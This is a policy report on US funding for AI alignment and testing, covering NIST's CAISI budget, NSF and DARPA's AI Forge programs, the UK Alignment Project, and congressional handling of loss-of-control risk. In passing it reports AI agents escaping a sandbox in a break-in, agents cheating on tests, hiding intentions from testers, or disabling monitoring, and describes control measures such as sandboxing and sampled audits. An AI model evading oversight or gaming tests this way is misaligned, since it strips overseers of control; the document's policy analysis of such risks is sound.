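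### The same ten million

The center's first appropriation under its new name was the same size as its first under the old name. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* proposed $831.9 million for the whole agency, with no program increases. A House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Senate Bill Summary* listed $1.605 billion. The compromise provided $1.847 billion, more than either chamber's figure. The House passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, Federal Budget IQ reported, and President Trump signed it on January 23, 2026.

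That total overstates how much NIST gained, because about $663 million of it was for projects that members of Congress had requested, many in their own states and districts. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), shows that money for NIST's own research programs fell by $13.3 million, to $843.9 million. Congress had also required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, so the cut had to come out of other work. The officials planned to protect the administration's priorities, including AI, and spread the cut across everything else.

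The center's share was at most $10 million, about 0.54% of what Congress gave NIST. The money was slow to arrive. NIST's spending plan was due around March 9, but on March 27 Gates and Szakal still listed it as under review in the executive branch.

### From $11 million to $27 million

In April 2026 the administration proposed to cut NIST's budget by more than half, to $853.9 million. It wanted to cut $52.9 million from basic measurement science, $29.5 million from quantum research and $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy, and to end a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers. The only program increase in the request was $16.053 million for CAISI.

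NIST justified the increase by saying the center would lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. The center would also analyze leading Chinese models and assess AI progress at home and abroad. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the added aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

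These reasons don't include loss of control. Rapid testing for "vulnerabilities" could cover it, as could a plan to improve tests for "dynamic and unpredictable real-world environments", and it would be strange for a center that assesses AI progress to ignore how well people can control the systems. But the people writing the justification had to persuade appropriators to make an exception in a year of deep cuts, and they cited hackers, weapons, China and free speech to do so.

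The request also shows what the $16 million would buy:

| Item | Increase |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for new staff | $5.1 million |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other services | $2.7 million |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.9 million |
| Equipment | $1.8 million |
| Grants | $0.8 million |
| Supplies, maintenance, travel and the rest | $0.7 million |

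NIST would add 34 posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles mentions alignment, though a research scientist could work on it. Only $0.8 million would go to grants, so even a budget about two and a half times as large would leave little for the outside safety research that the House Science leaders questioned in 2023. Some of the $3 million in contracts could also go to outside researchers.

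NIST proposed measuring success by the number of test reports it publishes on frontier models. It expects to publish eight in fiscal year 2027 with the budget increase and four without it, and 12 and five, respectively, in 2031. The number is easy to verify but doesn't reflect the difficulty of the subject. A fourth comparison of American and Chinese models would count as much as the first careful study of whether a model hides its intentions from testers, and would probably take less time.

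### Ten, eleven, twenty-seven, twenty-eight

The figures for the center's budget don't quite match. Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2026, but NIST describes an existing base of $11 million. NIST formally requested an increase of $16 million, to $27 million, while the Gates and Szakal slides of June 2026 show an increase from $11 million to $28 million.

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, contains the missing piece. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, of which $0.947 million is a routine adjustment for costs such as pay and health insurance. The other $16.053 million is the expansion of CAISI. If NIST credited the routine adjustment to the center, the formal figures work out exactly:

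- $10 million + $0.947 million = $10.947 million, or about $11 million
- $10.947 million + $16.053 million = $27 million

The June slides then seem to count the adjustment twice, by adding the full $17 million to a base that already included it.

This inference is uncertain because the adjustment is for all of NIST's AI work, and the center received less than a fifth of that money. Its proportionate share would be about $170,000, too little to raise $10 million to $11 million. NIST may instead have put some of its general AI money into the center, but it didn't explain the difference in its justification for the increase. The $27 million figure is safer to use because it appears in both the formal request and the House committee's paper.

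### A letter and a House bill

Twenty-six organizations wrote to the four leading House appropriators on April 21, 2026, to ask for full funding of NIST's AI work (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signers, none of them members of Congress, included groups worried about catastrophic risks, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, along with the software company Workday, a software industry association, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

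The signers asked Congress to raise NIST's AI funding above the 2026 levels, but did not name a sum. They listed interpretability, which includes the study of a model's internal activity, among the work to support. They argued mostly from American leadership, public trust and the administration's own AI Action Plan. They mentioned "potential risks" without saying which ones, though several signers discuss loss of control at length elsewhere. A coalition that includes Workday probably couldn't have agreed to say more about risks, and leaving out loss of control avoided putting off appropriators who find the subject far-fetched.

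Three weeks later, on May 13, the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The bill would give NIST about $1.3 billion, far more than the president requested, because it includes $274.6 million for members' projects and keeps the small-manufacturer program. NIST's own research would get $725 million, a few million less than the president requested. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the cut from 2026 at $119 million.

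The June slides give no separate House figure for CAISI. Under the House total, appropriators could still fund the center at $27 million, but only by cutting other NIST research at least as deeply as the president proposed. The Senate's bill might leave more room. It totals $81.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, compared with about $77.3 billion for the House bill.

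### Twenty million or a hundred

Congress still has not established the center in law, so Lutnick could rename it with an announcement, and a later secretary could close it the same way. Members of Congress offered several bills in 2026 to do so, and they disagreed most about its funding.

The first bill was Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on April 27, which begins with provisions for the center. In the text posted by Bill Sponsor, the center would evaluate the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems, a list broad enough to include loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to set up the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

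In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, large developers would report critical safety incidents to the center. FedScoop reported that the draft authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, while Axios wrote that it would "appropriate" the same sum. An authorization is far more likely in a bill of this kind, and it would not by itself give the center any money.

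Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, introduced with Representative Valerie Foushee, has moved furthest of the bills. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25 by 29 votes to 0. It would rename the office again, replacing "Standards" with "Security" to make it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up, makes the center's first duty to improve security and reduce "any risk of misuse". It then lists seven threats, including tampering, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks, much like the defense law's section on AI security. Companies could volunteer their models for tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The director could also evaluate any other AI system that seemed relevant, so testing for loss of control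 would be allowed but not required.

The center would have no power to regulate. It could publish its evaluations or keep them to itself, and no government could use information a company shared with the center to regulate that company's related activity. These terms make it easier for companies to take part, but if testers found a model that disabled its own monitoring, the center could not require the developer to act.

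The committee then moved the bill somewhat closer to loss of control. According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members adopted three amendments by voice vote:

- Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents.
- Foushee added research on explainability and interpretability.
- George Whitesides, a California Democrat, had the center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development.

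Whitesides's amendment covers AI that can build its own successors, which Mark Beall had described as a red line to another House committee a year earlier. All three sponsors were Democrats, but the Republican majority let the amendments through and then voted unanimously for the bill. Whitesides's amendment only calls for the center to watch for such AI, so nobody had to say whether the danger was speculative.

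None of these duties came with more money. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the administration had requested for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, a Texas Republican, said funding should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments, but he didn't want the number to endanger the bill later. The committee approved the $20 million.

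The bill's low authorization could make the center's funding easier to challenge. A House member can object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorized level. The center has no authorized level now, so that objection doesn't apply. If the bill became law unchanged, a $27 million appropriation for the center could face it, although the House often waives such objections.

The bill would let the center pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift that limit of 15. The highest salary in NIST's plan for the 34 new posts is $169,279, which is little for someone who could work at a frontier AI company.

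Seven of the ten bills the committee approved that day would give NIST new work, from measuring data centers' water use to tracking flaws in AI models. Six weeks earlier, House appropriators had voted to cut the research budget that would have to support much of that work.

### After December 11

The stopgap funding that keeps NIST running expires on December 11, 2026. On December 8, Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, had a text ready that would extend it to March 19, 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) includes full-year funding for Congress and for military construction and veterans, but it does not include the bill that funds NIST.

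If Congress passes Cole's text, the center will operate at roughly its 2026 funding rate for at least the first 170 days of the fiscal year. That is about $5.1 million on a base of $11 million a year, compared with about $12.6 million at the requested $27 million. The center can keep testing models despite the ban on new starts, but it can't count on the money for 34 more people.

NIST planned for the new posts to be filled for about three-quarters of the fiscal year on average. After March 19, only 195 days would remain, a little over half the year, so the center could not hire on that schedule even if Congress then approved the president's full request.

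## What public research money reaches alignment

CAISI spends little on outside research, so university researchers studying why models learn to cheat have to seek federal money elsewhere, mainly from NSF and DARPA. The main programs they could apply to don't have "alignment" in their names, so anyone adding up the money must first decide what to include.

### Three ways to count

By a narrow definition, a project counts as alignment research only if its stated subject is alignment or loss of control. A study of whether an AI agent will resist a shutdown command clearly qualifies. Other projects are harder to classify because researchers choose their words for the reviewers they expect. A computer scientist can spend years studying systems that learn the wrong goal without ever writing "alignment", so a search of grant titles for the word will miss that work. Another may use the word for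 teaching a chatbot to match customers' tastes, which has little to do with whether anyone could stop the chatbot.

A middle definition adds interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), robustness (getting a system to behave properly in conditions unlike its training) and evaluation of AI agents. A tool for finding hidden triggers in a model counts, even if the agency paying for it is worried only about Chinese saboteurs. A study of whether stickers on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car also counts, though we learn little from it about an agent that hides its cheating. Encrypting a model's weights doesn't count, because it protects them from theft but doesn't show how the model behaves.

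A broad definition includes everything that agencies call "trustworthy" or "secure" AI. The encryption project now counts, as does an audit of a bank's loan model for racial bias. Software that uses AI to catch hackers should probably be excluded, since it doesn't make the AI itself more secure.

Even a single grant can count differently depending on the definition. Grant Engine, a website that lists funding, describes an NSF project worth up to $400,000 that runs until July 2027. The researchers are testing how reliable their safety methods are by running small self-driving cars through a range of driving scenarios. The project adds nothing to the total under the narrow definition, because its subject is driving, and up to $400,000 under the broad one. Under the middle definition, it counts only if the robustness of cars is relevant to the robustness of chatbots.

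### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF shared the cost of the driving project with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk. The project almost certainly belongs to a joint program the two started in February 2023, three months before the Senate's first hearing with Sam Altman. NSF planned to spend $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024 on about nine projects a year, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four years, but the larger ones had to include an experiment on a working system.

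The program's purpose was unusually close to alignment. NSF wanted developers to be able to explain, with rigorous evidence, why a system would stay safe in unpredictable surroundings. Its list of undesirable behaviors included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes misalignment well. It expected that researchers would sometimes have to inspect a model's internal logic, because outside testing alone could miss unexpected behavior. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which is the subject of most AI security provisions Congress has passed since then.

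NSF later announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, roughly what it had planned for one year. Most went to work on physical systems. Princeton researchers are building a supervisor that intervenes when robots are about to do something unsafe. A University of Virginia team creates rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then improves the software. Two awards come close to the narrow definition. A Harvard group wants mathematical assurance that generative AI "will not stray from" its intended behavior, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois hopes, among other things, to "align AI systems with human values".

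NSF announced only the combined sum, so the narrow figure below is an estimate. It assumes the Harvard and UCLA projects each received about the average award, just under $1 million.

| Definition | The driving grant | The 11 announced projects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0 | About $1 million to $2 million |
| Middle | $0 or up to $400,000 | About $2 million if robots, cars and power grids don't count, and nearly $10.9 million if they do |
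| Broad | Up to $400,000 | $10.9 million |

There is a reasonable case for counting the robotics work as alignment research. The Princeton supervisor monitors a robot that nobody fully trusts and steps in when necessary, which is what control researchers want to do with AI agents. The case against is that a robot that misreads a room isn't trying to evade its supervisor, unlike an agent that interferes with its own logs. A method tested only on mistakes might fail against such an agent. Nobody will know how much of the robotics work carries over until researchers try it on language models.

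Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. If that was the only private money, taxpayers were to pay about $15 million of the planned $20 million. The foundation listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which suggests it expected to fund research close to the narrow definition, but much of the research NSF chose to fund was about cars and robots.

The last deadline for proposals was January 16, 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

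### Institutes and shared computers

NSF invests more than $700 million a year in AI, according to *Super Intelligence*, its main page on the subject. Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, NSF is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its public communications. CAISI has also been renamed, as shown in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new wording makes it harder to count alignment funding by keyword, because NSF now uses "super intelligence", which used to mean machines far more capable than people, for work on food production and supply chains.

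Part of the $700 million goes to the National AI Research Institutes, groups of universities that each work on a theme. NSF has usually given each institute around $20 million over five years. Many of the themes, such as farming and education, meet none of the three definitions. One institute, led by the University of Maryland, studies trustworthy AI in law and society, which meets the broad definition. Adding it to the 11 safety projects would nearly triple their total under the broad definition but wouldn't change the narrow total.

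Congress also provided $30 million in fiscal year 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, written for ARI. The resource gives researchers and students computing power, datasets and technical support. Dario Amodei made a similar recommendation to the Senate in 2023, because academics can't afford to run experiments on large models. The money doesn't meet any of the definitions by itself, because researchers in other fields, such as botany, can use the computers too. A fair count would include only the share of computing time that goes to safety projects.

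### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommended a technology program, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". These topics cover much of the middle definition, but the plan provided no funding.

The three agencies responded with a program called AI Forge. In January 2026 they brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA announced the program on June 1 and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* page.

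DARPA's research agenda *AI Forge* (2026) justifies public spending on the grounds that companies neglect the problems it covers because they lack "immediate commercial payoff". Many alignment researchers would accept this reasoning. The agency defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". Alignment researchers would call that alignment, and use "control" for containing models they can't trust.

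DARPA describes many AI failures as failures of intent and wants research on the two ways they arise. Developers may reward the wrong thing, the King Midas problem Stuart Russell described to the Senate. Or a model may learn something that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation. One challenge is to build models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high.

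A second challenge is to design sandboxes for agents that may not be trustworthy because their learned goals may differ from their operators'. DARPA's example is an automated scientist that exhibits "rogue behavior" and could cause physical harm. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing samples of the rest. It also wants evaluations that predict how agents will behave in real use, since capable agents can learn that they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn raised the same problem with the Senate in September.

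So some of this research meets even the narrow definition, although a search for programs with "alignment" in the title wouldn't find it. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a second round of challenges, which adds a research area on assurance and a challenge on controlling autonomous research and development. That could include AI systems that help build their successors.

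*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the AI Forge program's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects in August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan. In the first round, each project could receive up to $1.5 million for 12 months of work. The cap excludes computing costs, and each university can submit only one proposal per round. If the agencies chose ten projects, a number used here only for illustration, they would commit at most $15 million plus computing costs.

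Only American universities and military academies may lead a project, and the lead researcher has to be a citizen or permanent resident. Several of the best-known alignment groups, including Redwood Research and Apollo Research, aren't universities, so they could join only as partners, with approval. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* was posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, to reach that community. It explained that each university had to send a single response authorized by a senior official.

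GovSignals lists IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, among the sponsors. IARPA's TrojAI program, which looked for planted backdoors, meets the middle definition but not the narrow one, because IARPA designed it to counter attackers. The same is true of DARPA's earlier GARD program, which worked on defending models against inputs designed to fool them.

| Program | Sum | Years | Stated purpose | Definition |
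|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20 million planned, including $5 million of private money | Fiscal 2023 and 2024 | Systems that stay safe in unpredictable conditions | Narrow for one or two projects, middle for most if robots count |
| AI Research Institutes (NSF) | About $20 million each (estimate) | Usually five years each | Varies by theme | Broad for some, none for many |
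| National AI Research Resource (NSF) | $30 million | Fiscal 2026 | Computing power and data for researchers | None by itself |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Unclear | Final report in 2026 | Detecting planted backdoors | Middle |
| AI Forge (DARPA, NSF, CAISI) | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | From 2026 | Reliable and understandable AI for national security | Middle, and narrow in part |

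The figures in the second column can't be meaningfully totaled because they mix plans, estimates and ceilings, and some programs overlap. NSF helps run AI Forge, and the research resource is part of NSF's AI work. CAISI's own budget of up to $10 million would add more testing under the middle definition. The defense AI institutes that section 224 allows would add nothing yet.

### The proposed cuts to NSF

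All of NSF's programs depend on a budget that the administration has twice tried to cut by more than half. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked for $3.9 billion, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before. For 2027, the administration asked for roughly $4 billion, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

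The budget request would cut AI research much less than NSF as a whole. In a July briefing paper, the House Science Committee put the request for AI research at $655.2 million, at least 6 percent below the more than $700 million that NSF says it invests in AI each year. The agency's total budget would fall 55 percent, so AI's share would roughly double, to about a sixth.

Alignment researchers also get money from programs without AI in the title. A mathematician who proves theorems about how models learn, for example, may apply to an ordinary mathematics program. NSF expects that under the 2027 budget request it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. Reviewers who can fund so few proposals may well prefer established subjects. NSF was already short of money in 2021, when its director testified that it could fund only half of the proposals that deserved it.

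The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027, nearly five times the administration's request and far more than anyone proposes to spend. Congress hasn't settled the 2027 appropriation. Until it does, the stopgap law leaves researchers much better off than the president's request would.

### Alignment under its own name

The British government funds alignment research under that name. Its AI Security Institute, the counterpart of CAISI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. On the fund's front page, the institute defines alignment as "developing AI systems that operate according to our goals", which is very close to DARPA's definition of control.

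The UK government launched its AI Alignment Project with £15 million (about $20 million) one week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026, about £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft brought the total to more than £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). GovConExec reported the total as more than $36.3 million.

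The fund has awarded that money to over 60 projects in eight countries, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million that average about £450,000. Researchers can also get computing time and advice from the institute's staff. The fund made its first grants less than seven months after the launch, whereas AI Forge had made none after 13 months.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia as partners, along with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller private funds. The "CAISI" on the list is the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The American office with the same initials isn't a partner. Some Canadian support reaches researchers directly through the fund. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of its projects had received money from the Canadian institute's research program.

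Comparing the British total with US public funding needs some care, because some of the British money is private. OpenAI alone contributed about a fifth of the total, so governments paid at most around £21 million, and probably less. The "alignment" label is also an imperfect guide, because once a government offers money for alignment, researchers have a reason to describe neighboring work that way. Still, the label lets an outsider see what Britain is paying for without reading every abstract.

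The fund may also have only one round. In February, Capacity and GovConExec reported that a second would follow later in the year. Applications are now closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

British officials presented the fund partly as an aid to business. The UK government said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust. DARPA also hopes that AI Forge will speed up adoption. The two governments therefore gave a similar economic reason for similar research, though the British government was more willing to use the word "alignment".

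### Companies and foundations

Private funders may well spend more on alignment than the US government does, but nobody outside AI companies can give a total. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to award about $40 million, twice what NSF had planned for its whole joint program.

Companies' gifts to outside researchers, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million, are easy to see because the recipients announce them. The companies probably spend more in-house, on alignment researchers' salaries and the computing power they use. Companies have trouble separating this spending from ordinary product work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed to the Senate that developers disclose how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research, which would supply part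 of the in-house total.

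## Does the sorting steer the money?

The government pays for little alignment research under that name, and members of Congress often treat loss of control as speculative. It is natural to suppose that the second fact explains the first. Anyone who thinks so has to believe four things:

1. Members sort AI risks in a stable way, so a danger they call speculative in a hearing is still speculative to them when they vote on money.
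2. Bills and budget lines follow the sorting.
3. Agencies spend the money as the lines direct.
4. Alignment research therefore gets less money, or different money, than it would get without the sorting.

If the first three claims are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, there is about a 50 percent chance that all three are true.

### How stable the sorting is

Individual members change their minds. Obernolte joked about "Terminator" in 2024 and two years later co-wrote a bill that would make developers prepare for loss of control. Hawley cited warnings of extinction in his September letter to OpenAI, but 20 days later he was unsure AI would cause it. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that Democrats generally want stricter rules than Republicans do, but that lawmakers were "all over the map" even within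 each party.

Written lists of risks have changed much less than members' remarks. The Romney group's framework of April 2024, Lutnick's mission for CAISI in June 2025 and Obernolte's CAISI bill of June 2026 came from different people, but all three list cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and none lists loss of control. If members' remarks keep shifting while the lists stay the same, the lists are the better guide to what will be included in a budget.

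The chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate subcommittee that drafts the spending bill for NIST and NSF have both taken positions on AI risk. Jerry Moran, the chair and a Kansas Republican, signed the Romney framework. Chris Van Hollen, the senior Democrat, wrote to OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence for stable sorting is therefore fairly good among the legislators who matter most for funding, though it comes from a few documents.

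### Whether budget lines follow it

Moran's subcommittee is a good test of whether the sorting steers the money, because he put his list of extreme risks in writing in 2024. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the subcommittee's 2027 bill mentions artificial intelligence once, along with quantum science and advanced manufacturing, as a field in which the United States should stay at the forefront. It doesn't mention AI-assisted weapons or hacking. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also opens by describing AI research as a way to "enhance American competitiveness". The detailed instructions to agencies may include risks, but in their overview the appropriators presented AI research as an investment in the economy, which members can vote for without sorting risks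 at all.

The administration's request for CAISI fits the claim better, since NIST justified it by citing hackers and weapons. But the same request would have cut NIST's own cybersecurity research.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is harder to reconcile with the idea that practical risks attract money. It defends against hacking, which meets every test legislators use for a practical risk. Yet it has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president's 2027 budget proposed cutting as much as $707 million more. A source told Axios that President Trump associates the agency with its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. If so, the cuts came from a grudge and had nothing to do with how anyone classified hacking.

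Congress accepted only some of the cuts to CISA that Trump wanted for 2026 and advanced a $2.6 billion budget for the agency, CyberScoop reported. Perhaps members would have allowed deeper cuts if they had thought its work speculative. But House Democrats say their chamber's 2027 bill "dramatically cuts" cybersecurity funding.

The evidence that budget lines follow the sorting is weak. A practical label may help a program in Congress, but it doesn't guarantee money, and a program can get money without one. NSF started its program on safe learning systems in 2023 without any sorting by Congress.

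### Whether agencies follow the lines

Agencies keep to the totals Congress sets, but they have much more freedom over what they work on. CAISI's staff studied AI agents that cheat on tests, while its official mission named hackers and weapons. NIST had committed only about three-quarters of its new AI money by the end of fiscal year 2025.

The administration can also withhold money. In November the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warned that without stronger protective language, research agencies would remain exposed to attempts to delay and redirect their funding. The foundation campaigns for research budgets, so it has an interest in raising the alarm, but NIST's slow spending plan for 2026 is the kind of delay it warned about.

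Program managers' freedom over spending weakens the link between what members of Congress think and what researchers do. A manager who cares about misalignment can use security-testing money to fund research on it. Another manager, who doesn't share that concern, could spend an "AI safety" budget line on checking whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

### Less money, or different money

Nobody can observe how much funding alignment research would get if Congress didn't sort risks this way. The closest thing to an experiment is the renaming of the testing center. Congress allowed the center the same $10 million before and after its name changed and its mission narrowed, which suggests that the label didn't determine the amount.

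The comparison is imperfect because the presidency changed hands in between, prices rose, and appropriators may have copied the old figure. Still, it is some evidence that a broader mandate has little effect on funding.

The content of federal programs changed more than their funding. NSF's 2023 call covered systems that competently pursue the wrong objective and excluded work on defending against adversaries. AI Forge, its nearest successor, covers both AI control and adversarial robustness and serves national security agencies. Researchers can do alignment work in either program, but an applicant in 2026 has good reason to include an attacker in the proposed research. This is moderate evidence that the sorting has changed the kind of research the government offers to fund, but there is very little evidence that it has reduced the amount of funding.

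Britain's Alignment Project shows that a government can explicitly fund alignment research, but it doesn't show that Congress's sorting of AI risks prevents the US from doing the same. The two countries also differ in who controls research budgets and how quickly they can start a program.

### What the dates rule out

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the argument, because nothing Congress or the administration did before OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, 2026, could have been a response to it.

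The administration asked in April to raise CAISI's budget. In their June slides, Gates and Szakal describe CAISI's purpose as faster innovation, wider use of American AI abroad, and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". House appropriators approved their bill in May, and the House Science Committee approved the $20 million authorization in June. The incident does not explain the budget request, the stated purpose or the two approvals.

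Draft legislation already addressed loss of control. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 4, which would require large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control seven weeks before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped.

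Later decisions could reflect the incident. Senate appropriators announced a stopgap deal 12 days after the disclosure, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) explains that the package also extended three cybersecurity measures to December 11: a law that helps companies share information about threats, a fund for modernizing agencies' computers, and a system that protects federal networks. Such packages routinely include temporary extensions of expiring programs, so these extensions are weak evidence of a response to the break-in.

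Members then asked for rules. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The addition would fill the bill's most obvious gap and cost taxpayers almost nothing.

An October letter came closer to a request for agency funding. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to test models more rigorously for security threats and "sandbox evasion", according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). An agent can escape its sandbox without a human attacker, so the senators were treating a form of loss of control as a security problem. Rounds also sits on the Appropriations Committee, which makes him one of the few members who could turn such a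 request into funding.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on November 12, almost four months after the disclosure. Its bill for the science agencies would give NSF $8.8 billion, about the same as in 2026. NIST would get $1.1 billion, less than its 2026 budget even without the projects that individual members had requested. The summary gives no separate figure for CAISI. A figure well above the administration's April request would be the clearest sign that the break-in had changed a funding decision, and $10 million again would be a strong sign that it hadn't.

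An exception to the stopgap would be another sign, because it could let CAISI start hiring before the regular bill passes. The first six exceptions the U.S. House text of December 8 would add are for rural housing vouchers, rural electricity loans, a nutrition program for mothers and young children, food aid, the Moon program and Navy shipbuilding. The submarine items alone total more than $21 billion a year.

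So far, the incident has led to hearings, letters and proposed rules, but no funding decision clearly reflects it. The first budget request that officials could have revised throughout with the break-in in mind is the one for fiscal year 2028, which is not due until February 2027. In June, NIST's part of that request still had to go through the Commerce Department and the White House. Democrats will also control both chambers from January, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects them to press the administration on CISA's budget cuts and on guardrails for AI.

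In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates develop proposals long before anyone wants them, then attach them to whatever problem gets attention. This may explain why rules came first. When the break-in got attention, members already had bills on testing, kill switches and auditing available, but no comparable bill for a national alignment research program. If Kingdon is right, groups that want such a program should draft a bill before the next incident.

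### Other explanations

General cuts to science are the most obvious alternative explanation. For 2026 the administration asked to cut the science agencies in this part of the budget by 33 percent, or about $11.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Congress rejected most of that cut. The House bill for 2027 is $670 million below the 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee. That is less than 1 percent of the bill's total, but the bill would cut NIST's research by about 14 percent. A tight budget can explain why a new alignment program would struggle, but not what an agency chooses to study within its AI budget, because the administration has mostly protected AI from the cuts.

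White House priorities explain more of the funding than Congress's sorting does. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the president's science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Lawmakers questioned him about the cuts that day. The pledged $5 billion is for using AI to do science, not for studying whether AI obeys its users. The administration also renamed CAISI, asked to more than double its budget and wrote the plan that led to AI Forge. Congress mostly reacted to these choices.

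Committee jurisdiction explains the form of proposals. Members of the homeland security committees propose duties that CISA would enforce, members of the armed services committees propose Pentagon reviews, and the Science Committee works on NIST. Jurisdiction is hard to separate from the sorting, because legislators often call a danger practical when their own committee oversees an agency that can deal with it. If Congress gave one committee clear responsibility for loss of control and that committee then found money for it, jurisdiction would look like the main cause.

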